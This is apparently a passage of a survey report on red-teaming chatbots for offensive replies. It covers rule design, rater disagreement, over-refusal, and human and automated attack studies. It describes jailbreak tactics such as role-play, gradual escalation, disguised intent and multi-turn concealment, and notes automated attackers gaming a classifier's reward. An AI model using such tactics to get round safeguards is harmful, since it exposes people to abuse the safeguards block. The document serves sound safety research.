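Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) attributes the retreat to staff worries about unhealthy attachment to the chatbot and about minors seeing sexual material, and to investors' view that the risks were too large for a small commercial gain. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats before deciding. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions concern about both society and the company's reputation.

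### How context changes the verdict

Whether a reply counts as a safety failure can depend on the user's age. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which say the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with them. In August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter limits on explicit, violent and other risky content. Elgan (2026), a technology columnist, reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that this version may not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan takes the launch as an admission that the company knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but chooses not to for adults. This criticism goes too far for some of the limits, since an adult can reasonably want a gory story, but it is stronger for the rule about feelings, because adults grow attached to chatbots too.

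A business that builds on a model can change the model's tone, and OpenAI ranks the business's instructions above those of its customers. A comedy app can tell the model to mock everyone who signs in, but not for being gay, because a root-level rule forbids that and businesses can't override it. A tester who can't see the app's instructions may not know whether the business asked for the mockery she reports.

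Whether a fictional context makes a reply acceptable depends on the content. OpenAI forbids sexual content involving minors, even in fiction. It allows erotica and gore in artistic and other suitable contexts, although the sample answer to a request for a steamy story about two people on a train keeps the tension and leaves out the explicit detail. The rules are less clear for hateful dialogue, because the exception for hateful material covers critical, analytical and educational uses, with no mention of novels. This leaves little guidance for a novelist who needs a convincing racist character.

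Whether an offensive reply counts as a safety failure depends more on which trait it targets than on how much it hurts. OpenAI's chatbot may joke about a professor's height and hairline but may not supply taunts about a schoolboy's sexuality. It may write a flat-share advert that excludes parents but must leave out a line that excludes white people. These distinctions follow the list of protected characteristics, which is an imprecise guide to hurt. A man who is miserable about losing his hair may suffer more from a joke about it than a confident person would from a clumsy remark about religion. The list is better justified by what such remarks can lead to, since people have used contempt for protected groups to deny them homes, jobs and safety.

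Companies often defend an offensive reply by saying that the user provoked it. Provocation makes a large difference when the only person affected is the one who asked. In one example from OpenAI's rules, a user complains about a colleague who types slowly. A sarcastic reply about the colleague is a violation because the user only wanted sympathy, but the same reply might have been acceptable if she had asked for a joke at his expense. However, a user cannot consent on behalf of someone else. If a bully asks for new taunts to use on a gay classmate, the reply harms the classmate even though it pleases the bully.

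A disclaimer does not excuse a reply. OpenAI rejects a recruitment pamphlet for the Islamic State even when the chatbot first says that it does not endorse the group's views.

### People disagree, with each other and with themselves

People apply these rules differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to record this disagreement. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 173 raters from the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters for each. In the other, 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations. Raters answered yes, no or unsure to questions about harm, bias and other faults, and the researchers recorded each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity.

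The usual practice is to collect a few opinions on a reply and keep the majority verdict. Suppose that 58 of the 123 raters call a reply unsafe and 65 call it safe. A majority vote would label it safe, the same label it would give a reply that nobody objected to. If most of the 58 belong to the group that the reply mocks, the vote discards the opinions of the people best placed to notice the insult. A majority of three raters picked at random could easily have labelled the reply unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues argue against treating such a verdict as the single correct answer.

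Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that some raters may have no settled opinion to record. They searched PluriHarms, a collection in which people score how harmful requests are from 0 to 100, for requests that meant the same thing in different words. They found three such pairs, with 281 cases in which one person had scored both versions. The two scores were within 15 points in 70.8 per cent of cases and differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent (47 cases). One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another version of it.

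Three pairs is a very small sample, and the two reactor requests differ slightly in meaning. One openly asks for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms. The other asks for maximum power output while suppressing the automatic shutdown, which may sound like engineering to someone who knows little about reactors. The raters also scored requests, so the figure may not apply to chatbots' replies. In the same study, Ghafouri and colleagues count 35.66 per cent of 673 comparisons as inconsistent. This larger figure needs even more caution, because 392 of those comparisons came from pairs with a real difference in meaning, where a gap of 15 points could be correct.

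Other results are harder to attribute to wording. In a second collection, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The less consistent raters in PluriHarms also scored requests about 13 points lower for harm on average, so their inconsistency did not average out. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of requests. They leave open whether a model trained on the remaining scores would behave better.

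Raters who score consistently can still mean different things by the same word. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. "Harmful" has the same problem, since one rater may consider whether a reply would upset people and another whether it would injure them. Repeating the question won't reveal the mismatch, because each rater will give the same answer again. Automated evaluators that learn from such scores can reproduce the mismatch. Asking about offence, policy violations and harm in separate questions would at least show which one the raters disagree on.

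### Does offence belong under "safety"?

Some people who worry about weapons, fraud or loss of control over AI object to calling a rude chatbot unsafe. They suspect that much of the testing for offensive replies is done to protect brands. A screenshot of an insulting reply embarrasses a company within hours, and testers can produce one with little skill, so staff time goes to what journalists will notice. The company can then remove swear words and report progress on "safety" without examining more dangerous abilities.

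OpenAI and Anthropic both give this suspicion some support by acknowledging in their own documents that some of their rules protect the company. OpenAI lists preventing serious harm and maintaining its "license to operate" as separate goals of the Model Spec. Anthropic's constitution has Claude weigh legal, financial and reputational damage to Anthropic.

People who want offence to count as a safety issue answer that a company's motive for blocking a reply doesn't determine whether the reply would hurt anyone. A firm that blocks sexual images of real women for fear of a scandal still protects those women. The injuries also go beyond hurt feelings. Grok's undressing pictures humiliated identifiable people, some of them children. A system used by millions can also harm a group by repeatedly presenting it as stupid or dangerous, even when no single victim can be identified.

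Their opponents have a good reply to part of this, which is that most chatbot conversations are private and the person who reads the offensive text is often the person who worked to get it. A volunteer who coaxes out a slur for a screenshot has not been harmed. If each of those screenshots counts as a safety failure, the total is a poor measure of danger to anyone. To make it a useful measure, testers have to show who else could plausibly receive such a reply.

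An offensive reply that does little harm itself may still reveal a more dangerous weakness. If flattery gets a chatbot to abandon a root-level ban on slurs, the same flattery may weaken its refusals elsewhere, and testers can experiment with slurs much more safely than with poisons. This is a sensible reason to test for offensive replies, but the link is a hypothesis that needs checking on each model. A company may have added extra filters for poison recipes that it never applied to slurs.

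On balance, using a single label for everything from a swear word to a threat helps neither side. Profanity that a user requests is a matter of taste and product design, while targeted harassment, sexual material involving children and contempt for protected groups are safety matters under any definition that counts harm to people other than the company. The furniture shop's insult is a minor case because it is a real customer service fault but has only a small chance of hurting someone. Microsoft and other companies sort harmful content into categories before they rank reports, which is more useful than arguing over a single label.

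### Refusing too much

Over-refusal, where a chatbot turns down a legitimate request because it resembles a forbidden one, is itself a failure. OpenAI's rules, for example, count it as a violation if the chatbot answers a plain question about what happens during sex by saying it can't help with erotic content, or if it refuses to write a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful. Anthropic's constitution also treats needless refusals as a real downside and warns against lecturing people or assuming bad intent.

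Some of these refusals do the most harm to the people the rules should protect. A gay man may want help answering an abusive letter, and a chatbot that refuses because the letter contains slurs is useless to him. Content moderators need to sort and translate vile messages all day. OpenAI makes an exception for such work and lets the model translate, summarise or classify sensitive text that the user supplies, provided it adds nothing worse.

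A model can give the acceptable part of the help requested instead of refusing or complying fully. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced its old refusal style with this approach, called "safe completion". In the sample reply to a user who wants no white flatmates, the model writes a lively advert for the room but leaves out the racial condition.

Companies have less incentive to look for over-refusal, because a needless refusal seldom causes a scandal. A red team that counts only forbidden replies would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused every request. Researchers can correct for this by adding harmless requests that look suspicious, such as the question about sex or the abusive letter, and counting how many the chatbot refuses.

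## How do human testers find offensive replies?

Human testers find offensive replies by talking to a chatbot and adapting each message to its last answer, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. For example, a tester who notices that a chatbot sounds slightly harsh about one group can ask about that group next. The work is slow, though, and the results depend heavily on who does it.

### A session from start to finish

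A tester starts with a harm to look for, which the organisers may assign or let her choose. At the furniture shop, she might check whether the chatbot ridicules customers who write poor English. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic gave testers a short list of example topics and let them choose what to test. They also asked each tester to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation and describe the plan beforehand. This freedom of topic produced variety but left gaps. For instance, nobody asked for a harmful program, although the models were trained on computer code as well as prose.

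A tester also needs a chatbot to test. Ganguli and colleagues assigned models at random and didn't tell testers which one they had, which allows a fair comparison between models. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean university KAIST let people pick a chatbot they already used, which is closer to ordinary life.

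New testers often open the conversation by swearing. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an early Facebook study, found this unhelpful because existing filters easily caught such messages. The researchers rewrote their instructions to suggest that testers ask open questions on sensitive subjects. Testers then wrote fewer offensive messages themselves and drew more offensive replies from the chatbots.

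After each answer, the tester decides whether to continue the same line of questioning, change direction or start again. Because replies vary at random, Ganguli and colleagues showed testers two replies and asked them to pick the more harmful one, which gave them two chances at each turn to catch a bad reply.

The tester should save the whole conversation. Kim and colleagues' testers did this with a browser extension. They also noted which chatbot they had used, marked the decisive passage and explained why they considered it harmful.

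The last step is to rate the result. Xu and colleagues had testers rate every reply as it arrived and guess how much of the population would find it unsafe. Ganguli and colleagues asked for one score per conversation, from 0 (no success) to 4 (great success). Kim and colleagues used a four-point scale but also let testers mark a result as ambiguous, which they did for 14 of 82 attempts. Some of those replies mixed harmful and harmless passages. In others, the tester had asked for a stereotype so directly that a reply containing it proved little.

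### Kinds of approach

The simplest approach is to ask directly for the forbidden text. This takes seconds and is sometimes enough, as it was with Grok's undressing pictures. It also makes it easy for testers to pad their number of attempts. To complete more paid tasks, some of Ganguli and colleagues' testers asked for an insulting word for one group after another, changing only the group and the first letter. The researchers learned little from the extra attempts.

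In role-play, the tester asks the chatbot to speak as a hostile character. Anthropic's staff found that this worked even on a model trained to be harmless, because the model was helpful enough to play the part. Role-play was the most popular approach among Kim and colleagues' testers, who were trying to elicit contempt towards graduates of regional universities. They judged 26 of their 37 role-play attempts successful.

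In gradual escalation, a tester starts with an acceptable request and asks for a little more each time. All nine of the Korean attempts that pushed a chatbot towards harsher language succeeded, but this overstates how well the method works, since a tester would normally escalate only once a chatbot had begun to give way.

A tester can also hide their intent by giving the request an innocent purpose. This worked in all six Korean attempts, though six is too few to establish much. Asking a chatbot to report neutrally what people say about the group worked less often, in 7 of 16 attempts. Testers combined approaches, so these figures overlap and aren't a reliable way to rank the methods.

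Finally, a tester can ask an ordinary question about a sensitive subject, such as religion or immigration. Bad answers to these questions are the most worrying, because users who aren't trying to provoke the chatbot could get them too.

### The first large studies

Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers, people who do small jobs through a website, to have 14-message conversations with several chatbots and goad them into unsafe replies. They collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages. About 40 per cent of the messages were offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. If the chatbots wrote half of all the messages, roughly a quarter of their replies were offensive.

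The testers got better with practice. Within a conversation, the odds of an offensive reply rose by about 15 per cent with each message, a fivefold increase between a chatbot's first reply and its last. Xu and colleagues think that testers were discovering the particular chatbot's weaknesses. This is plausible, but the testers' own messages also became more offensive as conversations went on, so some of the rise may reflect stronger provocation. People who came back for further tasks had also been more successful from their first attempt.

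The researchers then used the conversations to build a better filter. To test it, they had people judge how different chatbots replied in 180 conversations that they had set aside. Facebook's best chatbot gave an acceptable reply 55 per cent of the time. With a filter trained on older data, the figure was 87.2 per cent, and with one trained on the testers' conversations it was 94.4 per cent. However, the 180 conversations were already written when the new filter was tested, so nobody could look for its particular weaknesses. A tester who could adapt to the filter would probably have provoked bad replies more than 5.6 per cent of the time.

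Ganguli and colleagues worked on a larger scale. They collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowdworkers and compared models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts in training. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain model that had seen one example of a conversation;
- a prompted model that had seen 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
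- a model using rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and offered the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for replies that the scoring model rated highly.

Testers considered about 35 per cent of their attacks successful. By their ratings, the 14 good examples made no discernible difference. Rejection sampling gave the best protection, although the researchers thought this was partly because it favoured evasive answers. Model size had no clear effect.

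The scoring model gave a different result for models trained with reinforcement learning, which were harder to provoke when they were larger. Ganguli and colleagues make this a main finding, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they had trained those models to score well with the same kind of scoring model that then assessed them. The people who talked to the models also reported no such trend.

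People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers compared their scores with the tester's own. Agreement among the four, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original tester. Someone other than the tester therefore needs to check whether an attack worked.

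In the reviewed conversations, testers most often tried to elicit discrimination and hate speech. They had relatively more success with lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct, perhaps because such replies are subtler. About 50 of the 324 testers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks, so the attacks were less varied than the number of testers might suggest.

### Single prompts and long conversations

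Later researchers have reused these early collections and sometimes adopted their definitions of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, one of whom judged replies with a classifier built from Xu and colleagues' data. He said his work had inherited the classifier's definition of toxicity.

Much of the later work has narrowed from conversations to single prompts. Xu and colleagues held conversations of 14 messages, and Ganguli and colleagues asked for four turns, but 19 of the 22 practitioners had worked only with single prompts, which are easier to collect and compare. Several of the 22 thought that longer conversations expose faults that single prompts miss. One had found that a model would refuse a dangerous question asked outright but answer it in detail after a conversation that concealed the purpose. Another said that some applications rarely fail on the first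 turn but become much easier to break later.

Only three of the practitioners had tested long conversations themselves, so much of this is informed opinion. Other research is consistent with it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study by Singhania and colleagues in which some models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns in English.

Some harms also appear only across several messages. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues mention chatbots that flirt, apply emotional pressure or persist after a user has rejected them. A compliment may be harmless on its own, but a user who has asked the chatbot to stop five times can reasonably object to another. A tester who reads each reply separately would pass all of them.

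Alvarado Garcia and colleagues use "socially embedded" to describe testing that also takes account of the law, language and culture around a conversation. One practitioner could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he did his research. The teams usually lacked the expertise to make such judgements. All 22 practitioners had a background in computer science, and none had worked with specialists from other fields on red-teaming.

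### Crowds and languages

At DEF CON in August 2023, leading AI companies opened their models to a public red-teaming event for the first time, according to a White House account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023). The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days. Each person held about eight conversations, which averaged 9.4 messages. The event included eight models, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*.

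Participants picked from 21 challenges on a board modelled on the quiz show Jeopardy. KQED reported that getting a model to defame a celebrity or make a false claim about a historical event earned 20 points, while getting it to show bias against a particular group earned 50. The scoring suggests that the organisers thought bias was harder to draw out or more important to find.

Austin Carson, one of the organisers, told KQED that people from different backgrounds write and reason differently, so a broad crowd will try things that a company's own team wouldn't. For that reason, the organisers brought in 220 community college students and others from 18 states (Business Wire, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*). CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. However, the size of the crowd doesn't prove that it found faults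 a small team would have missed. The organisers also set the tasks, so participants had more say in how to attack the models than in what counted as harm.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a public test in November and December 2024. More than 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in four models, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). The models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay, as reported in Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*.

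IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* says the agency spread the work so widely because no single party can test every language and culture. Roughly 40 people per country can expose local stereotypes that a developer in California has never heard of, although they can't represent everyone's view of what is insulting.

In a second Singapore challenge in 2026, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). Weaknesses were more pronounced in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. This is only indirect evidence about offensive replies, but it fits the weaker rejection of antisemitism in Persian that Anti-Defamation League researchers had observed. Hu, Hee and colleagues had already built a set of safety tests in Singlish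 (Singapore's colloquial English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil in *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025).

Practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had met similar problems. When one of them asked a model whether long use of a phone would affect his eyesight, the English answer sarcastically suggested that going blind now would save trouble later. The Chinese answer told him not to worry and to keep using his phone. Another practitioner found that a model could be safe in one language but fail when a sentence mixed several languages.

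A tester who only translates English prompts will miss insults that depend on local history, accents or schools. Conversational norms also differ, and a third practitioner pointed out that praising a question before answering it is normal in English but odd in Korean.

### Twenty people test a stereotype about themselves

Kim and colleagues studied a local insult, *jibangdae*, a derogatory Korean word for universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates many Koreans assume to be less able. People can easily defend the prejudice as a judgement of merit because university admission appears to depend on effort, although it also depends on family money and where a person lives. An outsider could see nothing wrong with a reply based on this stereotype.

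The researchers advertised on two Korean online forums, and 117 people volunteered. Each described the discomfort the stereotype had caused them and filled in a questionnaire on symptoms of trauma. The researchers turned away seven people who showed signs such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness, and gave them details of counselling services. They chose 20 participants and paid each $38 for a session of two hours or slightly more.

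After 20 minutes of training, the participants spent 45 minutes trying to draw out the stereotype, mostly from ChatGPT. They could adapt general templates from earlier research. Many struggled until their first success and then improved quickly. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them (63 per cent) successful.

The participants drew their best material from their own memories. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in his area wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He set up a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university and gossips about him afterwards. In the gossip, ChatGPT described the tutor as shabby and lacking in confidence, details that the participant had not supplied. Other participants recalled how a past slight had felt and asked questions likely to bring the feeling back. When a reply made them uneasy, they pressed further on that subject.

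Few of the faults participants found depended on rude words. The most common, in 35 of 81 replies, was an unstated assumption that regional graduates are inferior. In 27 replies, the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Some replies advised the user to overcome discrimination by personal effort, which participants consistently considered harmful. Participants found accurate statements about discrimination harder to judge, and some made themselves mark such replies as safe even though they found them painful.

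The researchers measured the participants' state of mind before and after the task. The effect size below is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
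| Esteem for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | – |

Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some began to take the chatbot's contemptuous replies as what other people privately believe. One said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

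In the interviews, however, participants described benefits, including pride in their skill, a more critical view of chatbots and satisfaction at protecting people like themselves. Fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short. One participant expressed mixed feelings, saying, "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry."

These benefits matter, but the evidence for the harms is stronger. The questionnaires showed no rise in positive feelings, and people who have just volunteered for a painful task have reason to call it worthwhile. The study also had no control group, so some of the distress might have come from spending 45 minutes with any abusive text. Kim and colleagues did not follow up with the participants to see how long the effects lasted.

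They also did not give the same task to outsiders, so we don't know whether the participants found more than other testers would have. The nearest evidence is an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. That supports using group members to judge replies, but it doesn't show that they are better at eliciting offensive ones.

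### Looking after testers

Content moderators also read abuse for a living. Kim and colleagues cite research in which moderators who reviewed images of child abuse had trauma symptoms at levels comparable to those of emergency workers. Testers have an additional burden because they must help produce the abuse. One KAIST participant felt guilty about inventing experiences to make her prompts more convincing. Another was ashamed of steering ChatGPT towards saying he was inferior.

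Ganguli and colleagues took advice from people who had worked on moderator safety. They warned testers about the content and told them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. Reviewers who read other people's conversations could preview the text, skip it, and talk to colleagues and researchers in a shared channel. Those reviewers reported little distress afterwards, averaging 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive on a scale from 0 to 4.

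This looks much better than the Korean result, but the two are hard to compare. Anthropic's figures came from 49 voluntary survey responses by 15 people, with no measurement beforehand, and the abuse they read was not usually chosen to target them. Kim and colleagues' participants had passed a trauma screening, so unscreened testers might fare worse. Screening can also exclude the people whom a stereotype has hurt most and who may know it best.

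How people are paid affects both their welfare and the results. The moderation experts advised Ganguli and colleagues to pay for time rather than for quotas, because quotas add stress. The researchers paid reviewers at least $20 an hour, but paid most testers $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations. They link this incentive to the repetitive requests for insults. Paying by the hour would remove the incentive, but organisers would then need another way to check that people were working.

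Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped early, had researchers trained in counselling watch for distress, and followed the task with a guided breathing exercise. Participants' distress still rose, and the study did not compare these safeguards, so it is unclear which of them helped. Kim and colleagues also suggest counting a chatbot's good replies as achievements. This would be easy to do, and several participants had found it comforting when a chatbot refused to insult them.

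### Who gets to test, and "security theatre"

Feffer and colleagues criticized as "security theater" exercises that reassure the public without a clear scope, method or rule on disclosure. Kim and colleagues connect the phrase to the choice of testers. A team of similar people may overlook whole kinds of harm, and the company can still announce that a red team has examined its model.

The makeup of the early teams gives some grounds for this. Of the 115 Anthropic testers who answered a survey about themselves, none was under 25 and only one identified as Hispanic or Latino. The people who write test collections have blind spots too. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues built a collection about stigmas and kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States, which would probably have excluded *jibangdae*.

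Organisers are now recruiting red-teamers more widely, as they did in Las Vegas and Singapore, which answers the complaint about who takes part. But participants may still have no influence over the tasks or over what the company does with the results, and Kim and colleagues warn that inclusion can become a way to extract a community's knowledge while giving it little in return. Outsiders who organise their own tests can also lose access to the models. OpenAI cut off one interviewee's laboratory for violating its terms of use, because the laboratory's safety research involved generating harmful text.

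A stronger answer to Feffer and colleagues' criticism is to show that testing changed something. Xu and colleagues trained a filter on their testers' conversations and measured the improvement, although the 94.4 per cent figure overstates it. Ganguli and colleagues addressed the complaint about disclosure by publishing their attacks, instructions and doubts, even though they expected that people might pick out the nastiest examples to embarrass Anthropic. Both approaches address the criticism more directly than recruiting a more varied team does, because a company can ignore a varied team's findings as easily as any other team's.

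## How do automated systems find offensive replies?

Automated systems find offensive replies by using one language model to generate questions for another and a separate program to score the answers. They can produce hundreds of thousands of questions, far more than the paid testers at Facebook or Anthropic wrote. But the questions tend to become repetitive, and the system finds only what the scoring program classifies as offensive.

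### The loop

In an automated test of the furniture shop's chatbot, a language model would play the customer. Testers tell this model, the question writer, what to look for, and it writes a message. The software sends the message to the chatbot, called the target, and the reply to an evaluator. The evaluator scores the reply, perhaps giving it a 0.9 probability of being offensive, and the score guides the next message.

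The software can show the question writer its earlier questions with their scores and prompt it for a better one. Developers can instead train the question writer on the scores, adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring questions become more likely. Training takes more computing power, but the question writer keeps what it has learned.

Neither approach needs access to the target's internals. Researchers who have that access can search directly for text that triggers a bad reply, but the result is often gibberish that no customer would type. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted to find failures that ordinary users might meet, so in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* they had a language model write natural questions. Much of the later work builds on their study.

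### Half a million questions

Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, the company's 280-billion-parameter language model. They also used Gopher to generate the questions. To evaluate the replies, they trained a much smaller version of Gopher to detect offensive ones, using conversations that Xu and colleagues at Facebook had collected from crowdworkers.

They compared four ways of generating questions:

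- In zero-shot generation, Gopher continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It saw no examples, and nothing in the heading mentioned offence.
- In few-shot generation, the researchers added five of the earlier questions to the list as examples. They favoured questions that had worked, so one with a score of 1 carried about 22,000 times the weight of one with a score of 0.
- In supervised learning, they trained Gopher to imitate the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.
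- In reinforcement learning, they trained it further by trial and error, with a larger reward the more certain the evaluator was that a reply was offensive.

The zero-shot method produced half a million different questions. The evaluator judged 18,444 of the replies (3.7 per cent) offensive, including any it flagged by mistake.

The table compares the methods. Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with other questions from the same method, so a lower figure means more variety. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that were unique. Reinforcement learning appears three times because the researchers varied a penalty that limits how far training can change the model that writes the questions.

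| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
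| Facebook crowdworkers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The weakest penalty gave by far the most successes, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot gave bad answers when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the question writer kept asking that. An engineer would learn about roughly one fault from a thousand of these successes.

Only about one in 27 zero-shot questions drew an offensive reply, yet they revealed more. Only 2.3 per cent of the questions were themselves offensive, so a polite user could have received many of the same replies. The researchers grouped the successful questions by wording and found that the chatbot went along with questions that assumed bad behaviour and gave vulgar answers about embarrassing moments. They also traced one joke about dyslexic people to 546 places in Gopher's training data. Outsiders couldn't trace Lee Luda's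 replies this way, but a developer with the data can find such text and remove it before training the next model.

Perez and colleagues also had the two models hold conversations of up to 16 messages. When the question writer was trying to provoke the chatbot, offensive replies became more common as the conversation went on. They were also more likely if the chatbot's previous replies had all been offensive. This supports ending a conversation once it turns abusive, which Microsoft's session limit for Bing did only crudely.

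### Why the questions converge

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* sets out the usual training objective before adding to it. The full title is *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), and without its additions the objective is to maximise:

E[ R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

- π is the question writer during training, or more exactly the probability it gives to each possible question.
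- y is the target's reply to a question from π.
- R(y) is the evaluator's score for that reply.
- π_ref is the reference model, normally the question writer as it was before this training.
- D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from the reference. It is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the questions x that π writes, and equals zero if the two models are identical.
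- β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting.
- E means the average over many questions and replies.

Perez and colleagues used a slightly different version, weighting the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α. They measured drift from the model that had already learned to imitate successful questions, rather than from the original Gopher, so the questions had begun to narrow before reinforcement learning started.

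For the objective above, the ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each question by e^(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that one question in 1,000 is about customers who complain, and the shop chatbot's replies to it score 0.9 on average. Replies to every other question score 0.1. If β is 0.5, the complaint question becomes about five times as likely relative to the others, but is still only 0.5 per cent of all questions. If β is 0.1, it becomes about 3,000 times as likely and makes up 75 per cent of all questions. The average score then rises from 0.1 to 0.7, although the system has found nothing new.

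Repetition does not reduce the question writer's reward, so the thousandth complaint question earns as much as the first. When Perez and colleagues lowered α from 0.4 to 0.3, for example, the success rate tripled and the share of unique three-word sequences fell from 60.5 to 23.3 per cent.

A strong penalty is not a good solution either, because it keeps the question writer close to a reference model that may be bad at provoking offensive replies. The starting point made a large difference in *No Offense Taken* (2023), a smaller test of the same four methods. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive replies only from 3.7 to 4.2 per cent when it began with a weak question writer. With a better one, the rate rose from 42 to 69 per cent, but the questions also became more alike.

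### Rewards for new questions

The obvious remedy is to reward novelty. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* adds two kinds of reward to the objective, one for keeping the question writer's choices varied and one for questions unlike its earlier ones. These rewards weaken the incentive to repeat a successful question. However, *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past questions can encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

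Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI instead separated the choice of what to look for from the choice of how to get it (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They used a language model to turn a collection of human attacks into thousands of specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. They then trained an attacker, their version of the question writer, to pursue those goals.

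The attacker made several attempts at each goal, and its reward depended on success, closeness to an example for the goal, difference from its earlier attempts, and length. The researchers multiplied these scores instead of adding them, so that high scores could not easily make up for a very low one. They penalised long attacks partly because the attacker could otherwise make an attempt seem different from earlier ones by adding irrelevant text.

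Measuring how much attacks differed was harder, because two attacks can concern unrelated subjects and still use the same trick, such as asking for a satirical article. Beutel and colleagues represented each attack as a list of numbers, removed the part that reflected the attack's goal, and compared what was left. This was meant to reward a new style or tactic rather than a new subject.

The method was tested on GPT-4 Turbo with 654 goals not used in training. OpenAI's moderation classifier labelled each attack as a success or failure. Higher diversity scores are better.

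| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no further training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning, as in Perez and colleagues | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt at a time in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts and a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

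The full method produced much more varied attacks with somewhat less success, but the success rates overstate how well the attacks worked. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their assigned goals, the versions trained on several attempts succeeded only 3 per cent of the time, and the simpler version 15 per cent. The attacker mostly produced whatever the moderation classifier would flag, regardless of the assigned goal. Results also varied considerably between training runs, especially for the curiosity method. That method's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their diversity score, so anyone using such scores should also read a sample of the attacks.

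Limited variety was still a problem in 2026. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from its best trained attackers. *CART* (2026) instructs its question writer to make its prompts differ from earlier ones, as its top priority.

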